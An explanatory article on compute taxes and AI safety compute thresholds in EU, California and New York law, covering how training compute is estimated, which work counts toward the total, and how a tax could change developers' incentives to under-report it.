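# Compute taxes and the misreporting of quantities that AI safety thresholds use

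## What are compute taxes and compute-based safety thresholds?

A compute tax is a levy based on the chips, chip time, arithmetic or data-centre electricity used for artificial intelligence (AI). A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a safety law places duties on the developer of an AI model. The European Union, California and New York have put thresholds into law. Taxes are at an earlier stage. Virginia's legislature has approved one on data centres' electricity use, and members of the US Congress proposed several more in the summer and autumn of 2026.

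Compute taxes and safety thresholds both depend on figures that come largely from the firms themselves. A firm that owes tax on its computation has a reason to declare less of it, and a safety regulator who uses the same figure could then overlook models that the law should cover. Such under-reporting is illegal. Splitting a training run between affiliates or moving it abroad may be lawful, in which case tax economists call it avoidance, but the result for the regulator can be much the same. No researcher has yet measured either response to a compute tax. The evidence comes from other taxes and from industries where inspectors already rely on meters, and it applies only partly to AI.

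### Compute, training and inference

Compute means the computation that trains or runs an AI model, and also the chips that supply it. Many of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. Inference is the use of the finished model. Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that developers need such hardware for both, because chips have to run the model again each time a user submits a query. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Faivre and Cen, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was trained on about 240 billion unique tokens, and Meta's later Llama 3 on 15 trillion, about sixty times as many.

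The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A training run takes so many steps that developers and legislators write the totals as powers of ten, and the basic sum is

training compute = number of chips × seconds of running × FLOP per second that each chip achieves.

Suppose for simplicity that each chip achieves 10^15 FLOP per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in under three hours, 10^25 in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days. The 10^25 run would take about 2.8 million chip-hours. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run would use about 5.6 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. A government could tax the run's FLOP, chip-hours or electricity. Converting between these measures requires assumptions, especially about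 how fast the chips actually ran, and developers can disagree in good faith about those assumptions and about which runs to include.

### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest thresholds and the highest fines. Its rules for model developers concern "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines for these rules gives an indicative test, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. There can be exceptions on either side of the threshold, such as a model above it that lacks generality.

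The provider of a general-purpose model (the firm that places it on the EU market under its own name) must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation covers computational resources and energy consumption, so a European regulator can already ask for two of the quantities that a compute tax might use.

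*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore "systemic risk", once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which brings heavier duties. The July 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus, kept this threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware that holds it. Open-source providers also lose their exemptions from some of the paperwork. Tax economists call such a threshold a notch, meaning a point where a small rise in one reported quantity causes a jump in cost.

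Crossing the threshold does not strictly determine which models face the duties. A provider above it can argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission may accept the argument and lift the duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can move the threshold itself. A developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption and the automatic notification, but may still face the duties.

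One firm's obligations can also depend on the training compute another firm reports. Someone who modifies an existing model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If the original developer understated its total, the limit would fall for every firm that builds on the model, and some of them could become providers because of the false figure.

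The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines for a breach of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for firms with a turnover above €500 million, so a firm with €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Even a negligent breach can be fined. A firm can also be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that the Commission has requested, so a false compute figure in such a reply is punishable whether or not the model is dangerous.

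The Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office used the new powers on 24 August to send its first formal requests to general-purpose providers, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

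California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) both define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's April 2026 comparison of the two statutes, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's count includes both integer and floating-point operations, and covers later modifications as well as the original training run. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

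In both states, the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These firms must write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and add summaries of their risk assessments to their transparency reports. In New York they must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

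New York adopted a revenue test only in 2026, when an amending bill, S8828, replaced the RAISE Act's compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. Compute still determines whether the law covers a developer, but how much the law requires now depends on revenue. The bill also delayed enforcement until January 2027 and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Violations include false statements. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. For the largest developers, these sums are tiny compared with the European maximum, so the legal risk of a false figure depends heavily on which regulator receives it.

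### The levies, by tax base

Proposals to tax AI differ mainly in their tax base, the quantity on which the authority charges the tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), by Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a US research centre, lists 34 kinds of proposal, from robotaxi fees to capital gains reform. Most have nothing to do with how much computation anyone performs. Three plainly do: a tax on data-centre electricity, a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. None of the 34 headings is a tax on FLOP.

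Chips are the most tangible base for a compute tax. The data-centre operator or the firm that ships the chips across a border would pay, and the tax authority would count the chips or assess their value. Because it falls on what a firm buys or owns, the tax on a chip is the same whether the chip is idle or in use.

Charging for use requires a different base, such as chip-hours or FLOP. The newsletter essay *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* includes both GPU hours and processing power in its definition of a compute tax. The closest bill in Congress is the Make AI Work for Americans Act, from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. It is meant to address the changes that AI brings to the workforce, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The bill charges for "computational processing", but Leahey (2026) noticed that it defines a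 unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data, which is an amount of data. A very large model could use thousands of times more FLOP than a small one to process the same 10 kilobytes, so the tax would be closer to a tax on text than to a tax on computation.

Electricity taxes have the most legislative support so far. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in August 2026 to charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas estimates the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies a base of 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The money could pay for public land, housing, infrastructure and hazardous waste clean-up. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the illustrative 10^25 run above would owe about $56,000. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has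 also called for an AI tax that considers data centres' energy use. Faivre and Cen write that Virginia's levy appears to be the first in the United States that depends directly on data-centre electricity. They note as an advantage that utilities already record consumption. However, meters cannot easily separate AI work from a data centre's other electricity use.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft in August 2026 for a gross receipts tax on the operators of US data centres. The draft makes helping people harmed by AI's economic effects a priority for the revenue. This is not a compute tax in the strict sense, since the amount owed depends on sales rather than compute, but it is relevant here because California and New York use revenue as a threshold.

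A token tax charges for the units that a model processes for its customers. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on the same day that Wyden released the draft. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the tax rate would depend on the official unemployment rate and that the revenue would go into a trust fund for job programmes, including housing construction, child care and elder care. Bill Gates has also suggested taxing tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. The weak point of such a tax is its unit, because developers cut text into tokens in different ways, and a model that uses longer tokens would owe less on the same page of writing. One sceptic in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubted that anyone could identify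 a single token when digital things can be divided and rearranged endlessly.

### The case for and against

Supporters usually begin with revenue. Ramzanali points out that the leading AI developers are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, which AI may displace. O’Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, argues that governments should prepare now for mass unemployment or a fiscal shock, and that taxation is among their most reliable and familiar tools.

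Faivre and Cen give three purposes for a compute tax: to discourage a harmful activity by pricing it, to move money to people AI makes worse off, and to pay for regulators, including the staff and auditing capacity that AI oversight lacks. They also note that Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation with a simple majority, whereas most other bills need a Senate supermajority to overcome a filibuster. A compute tax could therefore become federal law while a safety statute stayed blocked, and the tax return might then be the first compulsory federal record of how much compute a firm uses.

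In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue against taxing compute. They class it as "reproducible capital", something that firms can build more of, like machine tools. Investors in such capital need a normal return, the minimum that makes the investment worthwhile. A tax on that return leads them to build less, so the economy produces less and there is less to consume or tax. If the government instead taxes what people finally consume, it can raise the money without influencing how firms produce. This is the "production efficiency" principle that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971.

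A constant consumption tax raises the price of spending today and of spending in thirty years by the same proportion, so it gives nobody a reason to save less. But a tax on the return to capital makes later spending more expensive relative to spending now. If capital earns 5% a year after depreciation and the government takes 40% of that, the saver keeps 3%, and a dollar grows to $2.43 in thirty years instead of $4.32. Korinek and Lockwood prove that in their model a government can replace any constant tax on the return to capital with a higher consumption tax, adjusting labour taxes and transfers to match, so that no household loses and at least one gains. The proof needs some strong assumptions, including that people can borrow freely and that their relative productivity does not change over time.

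Korinek and Lockwood conclude that token taxes are sound when they fall on consumers and exempt business use, and that compute taxes are at best a fallback while humans remain the economy's main consumers. *The future of tax policy* (2026), their plainer version of the argument, compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the work.) The comparison is fair in that many industries need compute, but it has little bearing on a government that thinks it is getting too much compute too quickly.

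Their practical advice on compute taxes is to exempt AI development. This matters for safety thresholds because firms would then have no tax reason to understate their training compute, but they would have one to overstate it. A firm that runs both training and customer queries would save tax by labelling some of the queries as development, which raises its declared training compute. A safety regulator can probably tolerate that error more easily than understatement, although the firm would have to weigh the tax saving against the chance of crossing a threshold.

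Korinek and Lockwood see a case for taxing capital in several situations. Capital taxes can supplement consumption taxes where those are hard to collect, and the United States has no federal value-added tax. Chip producers may earn monopoly rents, which are returns above what was needed to get them to invest, and taxing rents does not discourage investment. In a distant second stage, where autonomous AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces, taxing their capital becomes the main source of revenue. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which humans discount the future, around 4% a year.

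The remaining argument for a tax, and the most relevant to policy today, is that it could slow automation. Korinek and Lockwood draw on work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. When a firm replaces workers with software, it does not count the fall in other workers' wages as a cost. A government could in principle compensate the workers who lose out, but redistribution is costly and politically uncertain. It can then be better to make labour-replacing technology more expensive from the start, so that firms put more effort into tools that raise what workers can do. The argument applies to taxes on robots, compute and tokens, but only until labour has lost most of its value, since there is then little left for technology to complement.

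Some people want the slowdown for wider reasons. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the tax, says in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that its advocates want to slow AI's rise as well as protect the tax base. The newsletter essay against compute taxes concedes that the economist Simon Johnson may be right that the tax is sensible for someone who simply wants less AI. Korinek and Lockwood state that they do not analyse taxes as a way to reduce AI's external harms, among which they mention existential risk. Their case is about raising revenue at the least economic cost, so they count the fall in investment against the tax, although supporters of slower AI want the tax for that reason.

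A tax might not slow the right thing. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers began choosing a tax before settling what it was for, and Leddy quotes their view that a specific tax on AI would do far less than its supporters hope. Analysts at the Tax Foundation prefer to tax profits, and fear that some of the current proposals would push data-centre investment abroad. A tax's purpose also affects reporting. A levy meant only to raise money can be low and broad, like Salinas's cent per kilowatt-hour. One meant to make a developer train less has to be large enough to change the decision to train, and a tax that large makes false declarations more profitable.

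### Where tax bases and thresholds meet

A firm that understates a number to the tax office will also look smaller under a safety law only if both authorities use that number or can derive one figure from the other. A tax on FLOP would use the same quantity as the European and American thresholds, but nobody in Congress has proposed one. A tax on receipts would overlap with the revenue tests in California and New York, though Wyden's draft covers the receipts of data-centre operators, while the state laws count all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Other tax bases are only loosely related to the safety thresholds. This has an advantage, because a figure that the firm had no reason to adjust for the safety regulator can serve as a rough check on one that it did have reason to adjust.

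| Tax base | Levy or proposal | Nearest threshold quantity | How far they coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, bought or shipped | Equipment tax, chip tariff, export fee | Training FLOP | Barely. Chip numbers set a ceiling on compute but do not show its use. |
| Chip-hours | General proposals | Training FLOP | Partly. Conversion needs the speed achieved, and the hours include inference. |
| FLOP | General proposals | Training FLOP (10^23, 10^25, 10^26) | Fully for training. A tax on all FLOP would also cover inference. |
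| Data-centre electricity | Virginia's tax, Salinas bill | Training FLOP | Loosely. The meter covers all work in the building. |
| Data-centre receipts | Wyden draft | Annual revenue ($500 million) | Same kind of quantity, but for operators instead of developers and their affiliates. |
| Data processed, in 10-kilobyte units | Kelly bill | None | Not at all. The FLOP per kilobyte vary with the model. |
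| Tokens | Casar bill | None | Not at all. Tokens measure use after training, though token sales feed into revenue. |

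## How is training compute counted, and how far can honest counts differ?

Developers can estimate training compute from the chips they used, or from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods, which give only an approximation because details such as chip drivers and software settings affect the exact number of operations. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

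### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based method splits the speed that each chip achieves into two factors, its peak speed and its utilisation:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of running × peak FLOP per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak performance that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. In *Estimation*, the methods page of its public database of AI models, the research group Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large training runs.

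A chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it uses half as many bits to store each number. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit operation normally counts the same as a 32-bit one, so a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could double its FLOP in the same chip-hours. That would double a tax on FLOP but not change a tax on chip-hours. If the developer does not publish the number format, outsiders have to guess it. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, which was trained for a week on a single chip. Its total could be off by a factor of four because outsiders don't know the number format or which of the chip's circuits did the work.

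The method counts everything the chips did, whatever the training technique. This makes it simple, but the total cannot show how much computation each activity used. When a chip runs two jobs at once, engineers cannot measure the utilisation of each. The method also misses work done on other firms' chips, for example when a developer pays to use another company's model.

### Counting from the model

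The architecture-based method ignores the chips. For a standard language model the formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six comes from the two passes the model makes over each token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the chip multiplies one number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, for two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, and takes about twice as many, or four FLOP per parameter.

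A token counts toward training compute each time the model trains on it. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens. Another model in the annex, with 600 million parameters, used more compute than one with 3.8 billion because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

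The formula needs adjusting in some cases. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count. If a developer freezes some of a model's parameters during further training, the frozen ones take four FLOP per token instead of six. The formula also leaves out the attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in a text to one another and takes more compute as texts get longer.

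The discrepancy is much larger for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with binary operations. Based on its lower energy use, Erben and colleagues suggest that the six could fall to as little as 0.16, a 38-fold reduction. The European Commission instead wants developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

Epoch AI prefers the architecture-based method when it has enough information, because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulators. That method works for any training technique, and developers are usually more secretive about a model's design and the size of its training data than about their chips.

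### One model through both methods

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few large models with enough published detail to illustrate both methods. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s. The estimate in the JRC study, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A more detailed calculation that accounts for attention and a small share of very long training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more.

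The hardware-based sum needs a running time and a utilisation rate. Assume for illustration that the run lasted 75 days at 40% utilisation:

16,384 chips × (75 × 86,400 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second) × 0.4 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results are about 10% apart. But if utilisation were 30%, the hardware-based figure would be 3.2 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 5.3 × 10^25. Outsiders have to assume a value for utilisation, which Meta can measure. This is partly why Epoch AI gives even its most reliable estimates a margin of a factor of three, and its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 a factor of about 31. All these figures for Llama fall between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 threshold of California and New York, so the differences would not change its legal position.

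The methods are also less independent than they look. Engineers often measure "model FLOP utilisation", which compares the tokens that a cluster processes per second with the number it could process at peak speed. To calculate it, they need the FLOP per token, and they usually take that from the architecture. If they then put this utilisation into the hardware-based formula, the chips and their peak speed cancel out:

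chips × peak × seconds × (tokens per second × 6 × parameters) ÷ (chips × peak) = 6 × parameters × tokens.

The second estimate then only repeats the first, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. An independent estimate requires utilisation measured on the chips.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database, for models whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a gap of about two is only one standard deviation above the average. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18.

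The 1.18 is the square root of 1.4. Nobody has measured how close the geometric mean comes to the true total, and averaging does not help if both methods leave out the same work. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which would be about 6% lower when the estimates differ by a factor of two. No tax depended on these 23 pairs, so the 1.4 reflects ordinary disagreement. A developer that paid tax on the figure and could choose its method would have a reason to report the lower estimate each time. If the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, its declared total would be 29% below the higher one.

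One of the European Commission's examples suggests that the gap can be larger. "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates that training took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture-based formula would give the same total only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Either utilisation was much lower than the Commission assumed, or the chips also did work that the formula leaves out.

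### The Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. It allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, especially before training is complete. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement.

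The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so if a developer reports R, the true total may lie anywhere from 0.7R to 1.3R. The developer can therefore understate the true total by up to 23% or overstate it by up to 43%. A model that took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could appear in the developer's records as 9.7 × 10^24, which is within the margin and below the EU threshold. The best-judgement condition does not allow developers to aim for the low end, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish deliberate understatement from a series of cautious assumptions.

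Understating training compute by 23% matters under a threshold only to developers whose models are just above it, but under a tax on each FLOP it would cut any developer's bill by 23%, whatever the model's size.

Some respondents to the European Commission's 2025 consultation thought training compute was too weak a measure even with no tax on it. *GPAI Consultation*, the reply from the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe, opposed using it to define general-purpose models because the number of FLOP is hard to determine and imprecise, and creates an incentive to avoid regulation. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, but kept it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

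### Which computation belongs in the total

The 30% margin covers measurement errors, but developers first have to decide which computation to include, and the same model can have two correct totals depending on the rule they use. Erben and colleagues would include computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. For the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission uses a broader rule and counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For other models, including when applying the 10^23 test, it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

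*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all of a project's costs and compute, including branches that the developer did not select. It exempts open resources that the developer obtained for free and activities that serve only to reduce risks to society. It also recommends accepting reasonable estimates, requiring itemised reports, setting separate thresholds for cost and compute, and updating the rules regularly. A 2024 guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts only end-to-end training and excludes discarded branches, which Casper, Bailey and Schreier think would let developers omit large parts of their work.

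Fine-tuning is further training on more specialised examples after the main run, called pre-training. The JRC study and the Commission count its compute towards the training total, while Epoch AI records it in a separate column of its database. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common form added about 1% to the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the outcomes, can take much more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training. The count also depends on whether it includes the compute used to generate the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Excluding the games would have reduced the total by more than 99%. Erben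 and colleagues would include them because the games depended on the state of the model at the time.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to produce this data if other developers could reuse it, just as nobody counts the effort behind human writing. The European Commission includes this compute, even for rejected data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and doesn't publish the data, it has to count the compute for all 100.

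Developers do not always know how much compute went into a model. The report on *X-Coder* (2026), a model for programming competitions, gives the chip time for fine-tuning (128 chips for 220 hours) and reinforcement learning (32 chips for seven days). For the synthetic data, it gives only the number of candidate solutions (1.6 million) and test executions (about 24 million), because prices and deployment choices vary among the suppliers of the "teacher" models that write the solutions.

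**Teacher models.** In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's compute only while it is teaching, and Casper and colleagues would include its training as well. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned from DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for V3, a figure that excluded R1's training.

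Developers test many ideas before the final run, and sometimes train several versions and keep the best. Erben and colleagues would not count the discarded work, arguing that it adds more to general knowledge than to one model's capabilities. The European Commission likewise excludes experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them.

There is little public evidence about how much compute this leaves out. Ceramic AI's *The Yield Rate of Large Training Clusters*, a company blog post, estimates that the models Meta released in the first part of 2025 accounted for about 3% of its chips' capacity, or about 10% if Meta used only 100,000 chips for training. This is a rough guess, and some of the other chips were probably serving users. But if the estimate is even approximately right, a tax on all compute would have a base many times larger than the total that the safety rules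 count.

Developers can combine the parameters of several trained models, or start a new model from existing ones. The European Commission counts the compute behind all of the combined parameters. For straightforward merging, Erben and colleagues would count any shared base model once and add the compute used separately for each version. But for a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest. In their example of ten models of 10^25 FLOP each combined in this way, the default gives 10^25 FLOP, while adding them up gives 10^26. They acknowledge that developers could use this method to hide FLOP, and suggest that regulators reconsider this default if there is evidence that it happens.

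Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. They rounded this figure up from 18%, the gap between each estimate and the geometric mean in their comparison. They argue that an error of this size hardly matters when thresholds are ten times apart. Under a tax proportional to FLOP, however, the exemption could lower a developer's bill by up to 20%.

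### The same project under a FLOP tax

The table applies these rules to an imaginary project that uses 22 × 10^24 FLOP. All columns except the last are in units of 10^24 FLOP. The last column assumes a tax of $100,000 per 10^24 FLOP, which is about 36 cents per chip-hour if a chip achieves 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Activity | Compute used | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Tax if included |
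|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | $800,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $100,000 |
| Unpublished, reusable synthetic data | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | $150,000 |
| Training a teacher model | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | $500,000 |
| Failed runs and experiments | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | $600,000 |
| Safety tests | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $50,000 |
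| Total | 22.0 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | $2,200,000 |

A developer could defend any of these totals in a scientific paper. The choice already matters to a safety regulator, because the project exceeds the EU threshold under the Commission's rules but not under the JRC study's rules. If the developer also used the 20% exemption to leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its total would fall to 8.0.

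Under a FLOP tax, each of these choices would change how much the developer owes. Suppose a tax law used the Commission's definition, so the developer owed $1.05 million. Publishing the synthetic data would save it $150,000 and also reduce its total to 9.0, below the safety threshold. Researchers often publish data for good reasons, and an official who saw the lower total would have no grounds to call it false. The developer would also save tax by classifying a run as an exploratory experiment instead of a stage in training the final model, and in borderline cases either description would be honest. Reported compute could therefore fall even if developers ran the same computations and made no false statements.

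A tax office would more naturally tax all the compute a firm buys. A cloud company's bill is the same whether a run succeeds or fails, and the tax office would not need to ask whether the work improved a particular model. The taxed total would also include inference.

Taxing all compute would remove most disputes about classification but not those about measurement. If the tax office converted a cloud bill's chip-hours into FLOP by assuming the chips ran at peak speed, the illustrative Llama run would come to about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times the hardware-based estimate and just above the California and New York threshold. A safety regulator that copied the tax figure would wrongly count the model as above the threshold.

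Any exemption from a tax on all compute would bring back the classification problem. Outside records can help establish how many chips a firm used and for how long, but the split between training, experiments and synthetic data comes from the firm's own accounts. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques, partly because developers might have to run them on separate hardware to measure them. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend would at least show the split. If a developer moved a run from "training" to "experiments", the regulator would see one entry fall and another rise by the same amount.

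## How would a tax change what a firm gains by under-reporting?

Honest choices of method can already move a declared total by 20% or 30%. Whether a firm would knowingly declare a false figure depends on what it would save if undetected and what it would pay if caught. *Income tax evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) provides the standard model of this choice, for individuals declaring their income.

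### The standard model of evasion

In the model, a taxpayer decides how much income to declare. The taxpayer always pays the normal rate on the declared part. On the undeclared part, the taxpayer pays a higher penalty rate if the tax office discovers it and nothing otherwise. In *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the theory, Sandmo compares this choice to an investor dividing money between a safe asset and a risky one.

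For a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average outcome, the model comes down to one inequality. Let p be the chance of detection and θ the fine as a share of the unpaid tax. Hiding a dollar of tax saves a dollar and costs p × (1 + θ) dollars on average, so under-reporting pays if

p × (1 + θ) < 1.

If the fine is 20% of the unpaid tax and the firm puts the chance of detection at 5%, hiding a dollar of tax costs it 6 cents on average, because a firm that is caught owes the dollar plus the fine. Paying the tax is cheaper only if the firm puts the chance of detection above 83%. With a 75% fine, the US civil penalty for tax fraud, that threshold falls to 57%.

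The 1972 model charged the penalty on hidden income, so whether evasion was profitable depended on the tax rate. With a 10% tax and a 30% penalty rate, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to make evasion unprofitable. If the government doubles the tax and leaves the penalty alone, the chance must be two in three. Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that the fine often depends on the unpaid tax instead. The fine then rises with the tax, so the tax rate no longer affects whether evasion is profitable. *Income Tax Evasion Dynamics* (2011) describes this result as the tax rate having no influence on the extent of evasion. That is exactly true for a risk-neutral taxpayer, but a risk-averse one would hide slightly less at a higher rate, because the tax leaves it poorer and, on the usual assumption, more cautious.

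A fine proportional to the unpaid compute tax would therefore deter a risk-neutral firm equally well at a 1% rate and a 20% rate, while a fixed fine would deter less as the rate rose. Even with a proportional fine, high rates carry more risk of under-reporting than the inequality suggests, because concealment takes effort and risks a scandal however much tax it saves. A firm that would not bother to save $300,000 this way might do so to save $30 million.

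Taken literally, the inequality also implies that a firm that gains from hiding anything should hide everything. No developer could plausibly declare zero compute. Stantcheva (2021), in *Lecture 7*, from a Harvard course on public economics, deals with this by letting the chance of detection rise with the amount hidden. The firm then hides more until

p × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε) = 1,

where ε is the percentage rise in the chance of detection when the hidden amount grows by 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of detection equals the share of its compute that a firm hides, and that the fine is two-thirds of the unpaid tax. A firm that hides a share s saves s of its tax bill and expects to pay back 5/3 × s². The difference is largest when s is 30%, and the firm then keeps on average 15% of the tax it owed. Nobody has measured how the chance of detection rises with hidden compute, so the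 30% is only an example of how a moderate understatement can be the most profitable one.

### How well the model fits AI developers

If people followed the inequality alone, evasion would be far more common than it is. Sandmo gives several explanations, including that taxpayers overestimate the chance of discovery and that employers report wages directly to the tax office, which makes hiding them pointless. Some people also fear disgrace or would feel guilty. Sandmo models this guilt as a "conscience tax", so evasion has to bring in more than the expected penalty before anyone starts.

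These explanations apply to companies unevenly. Conscience can influence the people who sign a company's tax return, but not the company itself. A developer that runs its own chips has no employer to report its figures, although an electricity utility could report part of them. Stantcheva's explanation of why large employers rarely help their staff to cheat seems to apply better. A complex business needs accurate records to function, and a single employee can expose a false return. At a developer, many engineers know roughly how large a training run was.

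The US audit rate, which Stantcheva puts at about 1%, is a poor guide to how often AI developers would be audited because it covers a whole population of taxpayers. Few developers train models near 10^26 FLOP, and a tax office could audit all of them every year. A firm's risk of being penalized for under-reporting would then depend on whether an audit uncovered the true total and whether the authority could prove that the firm had misreported it.

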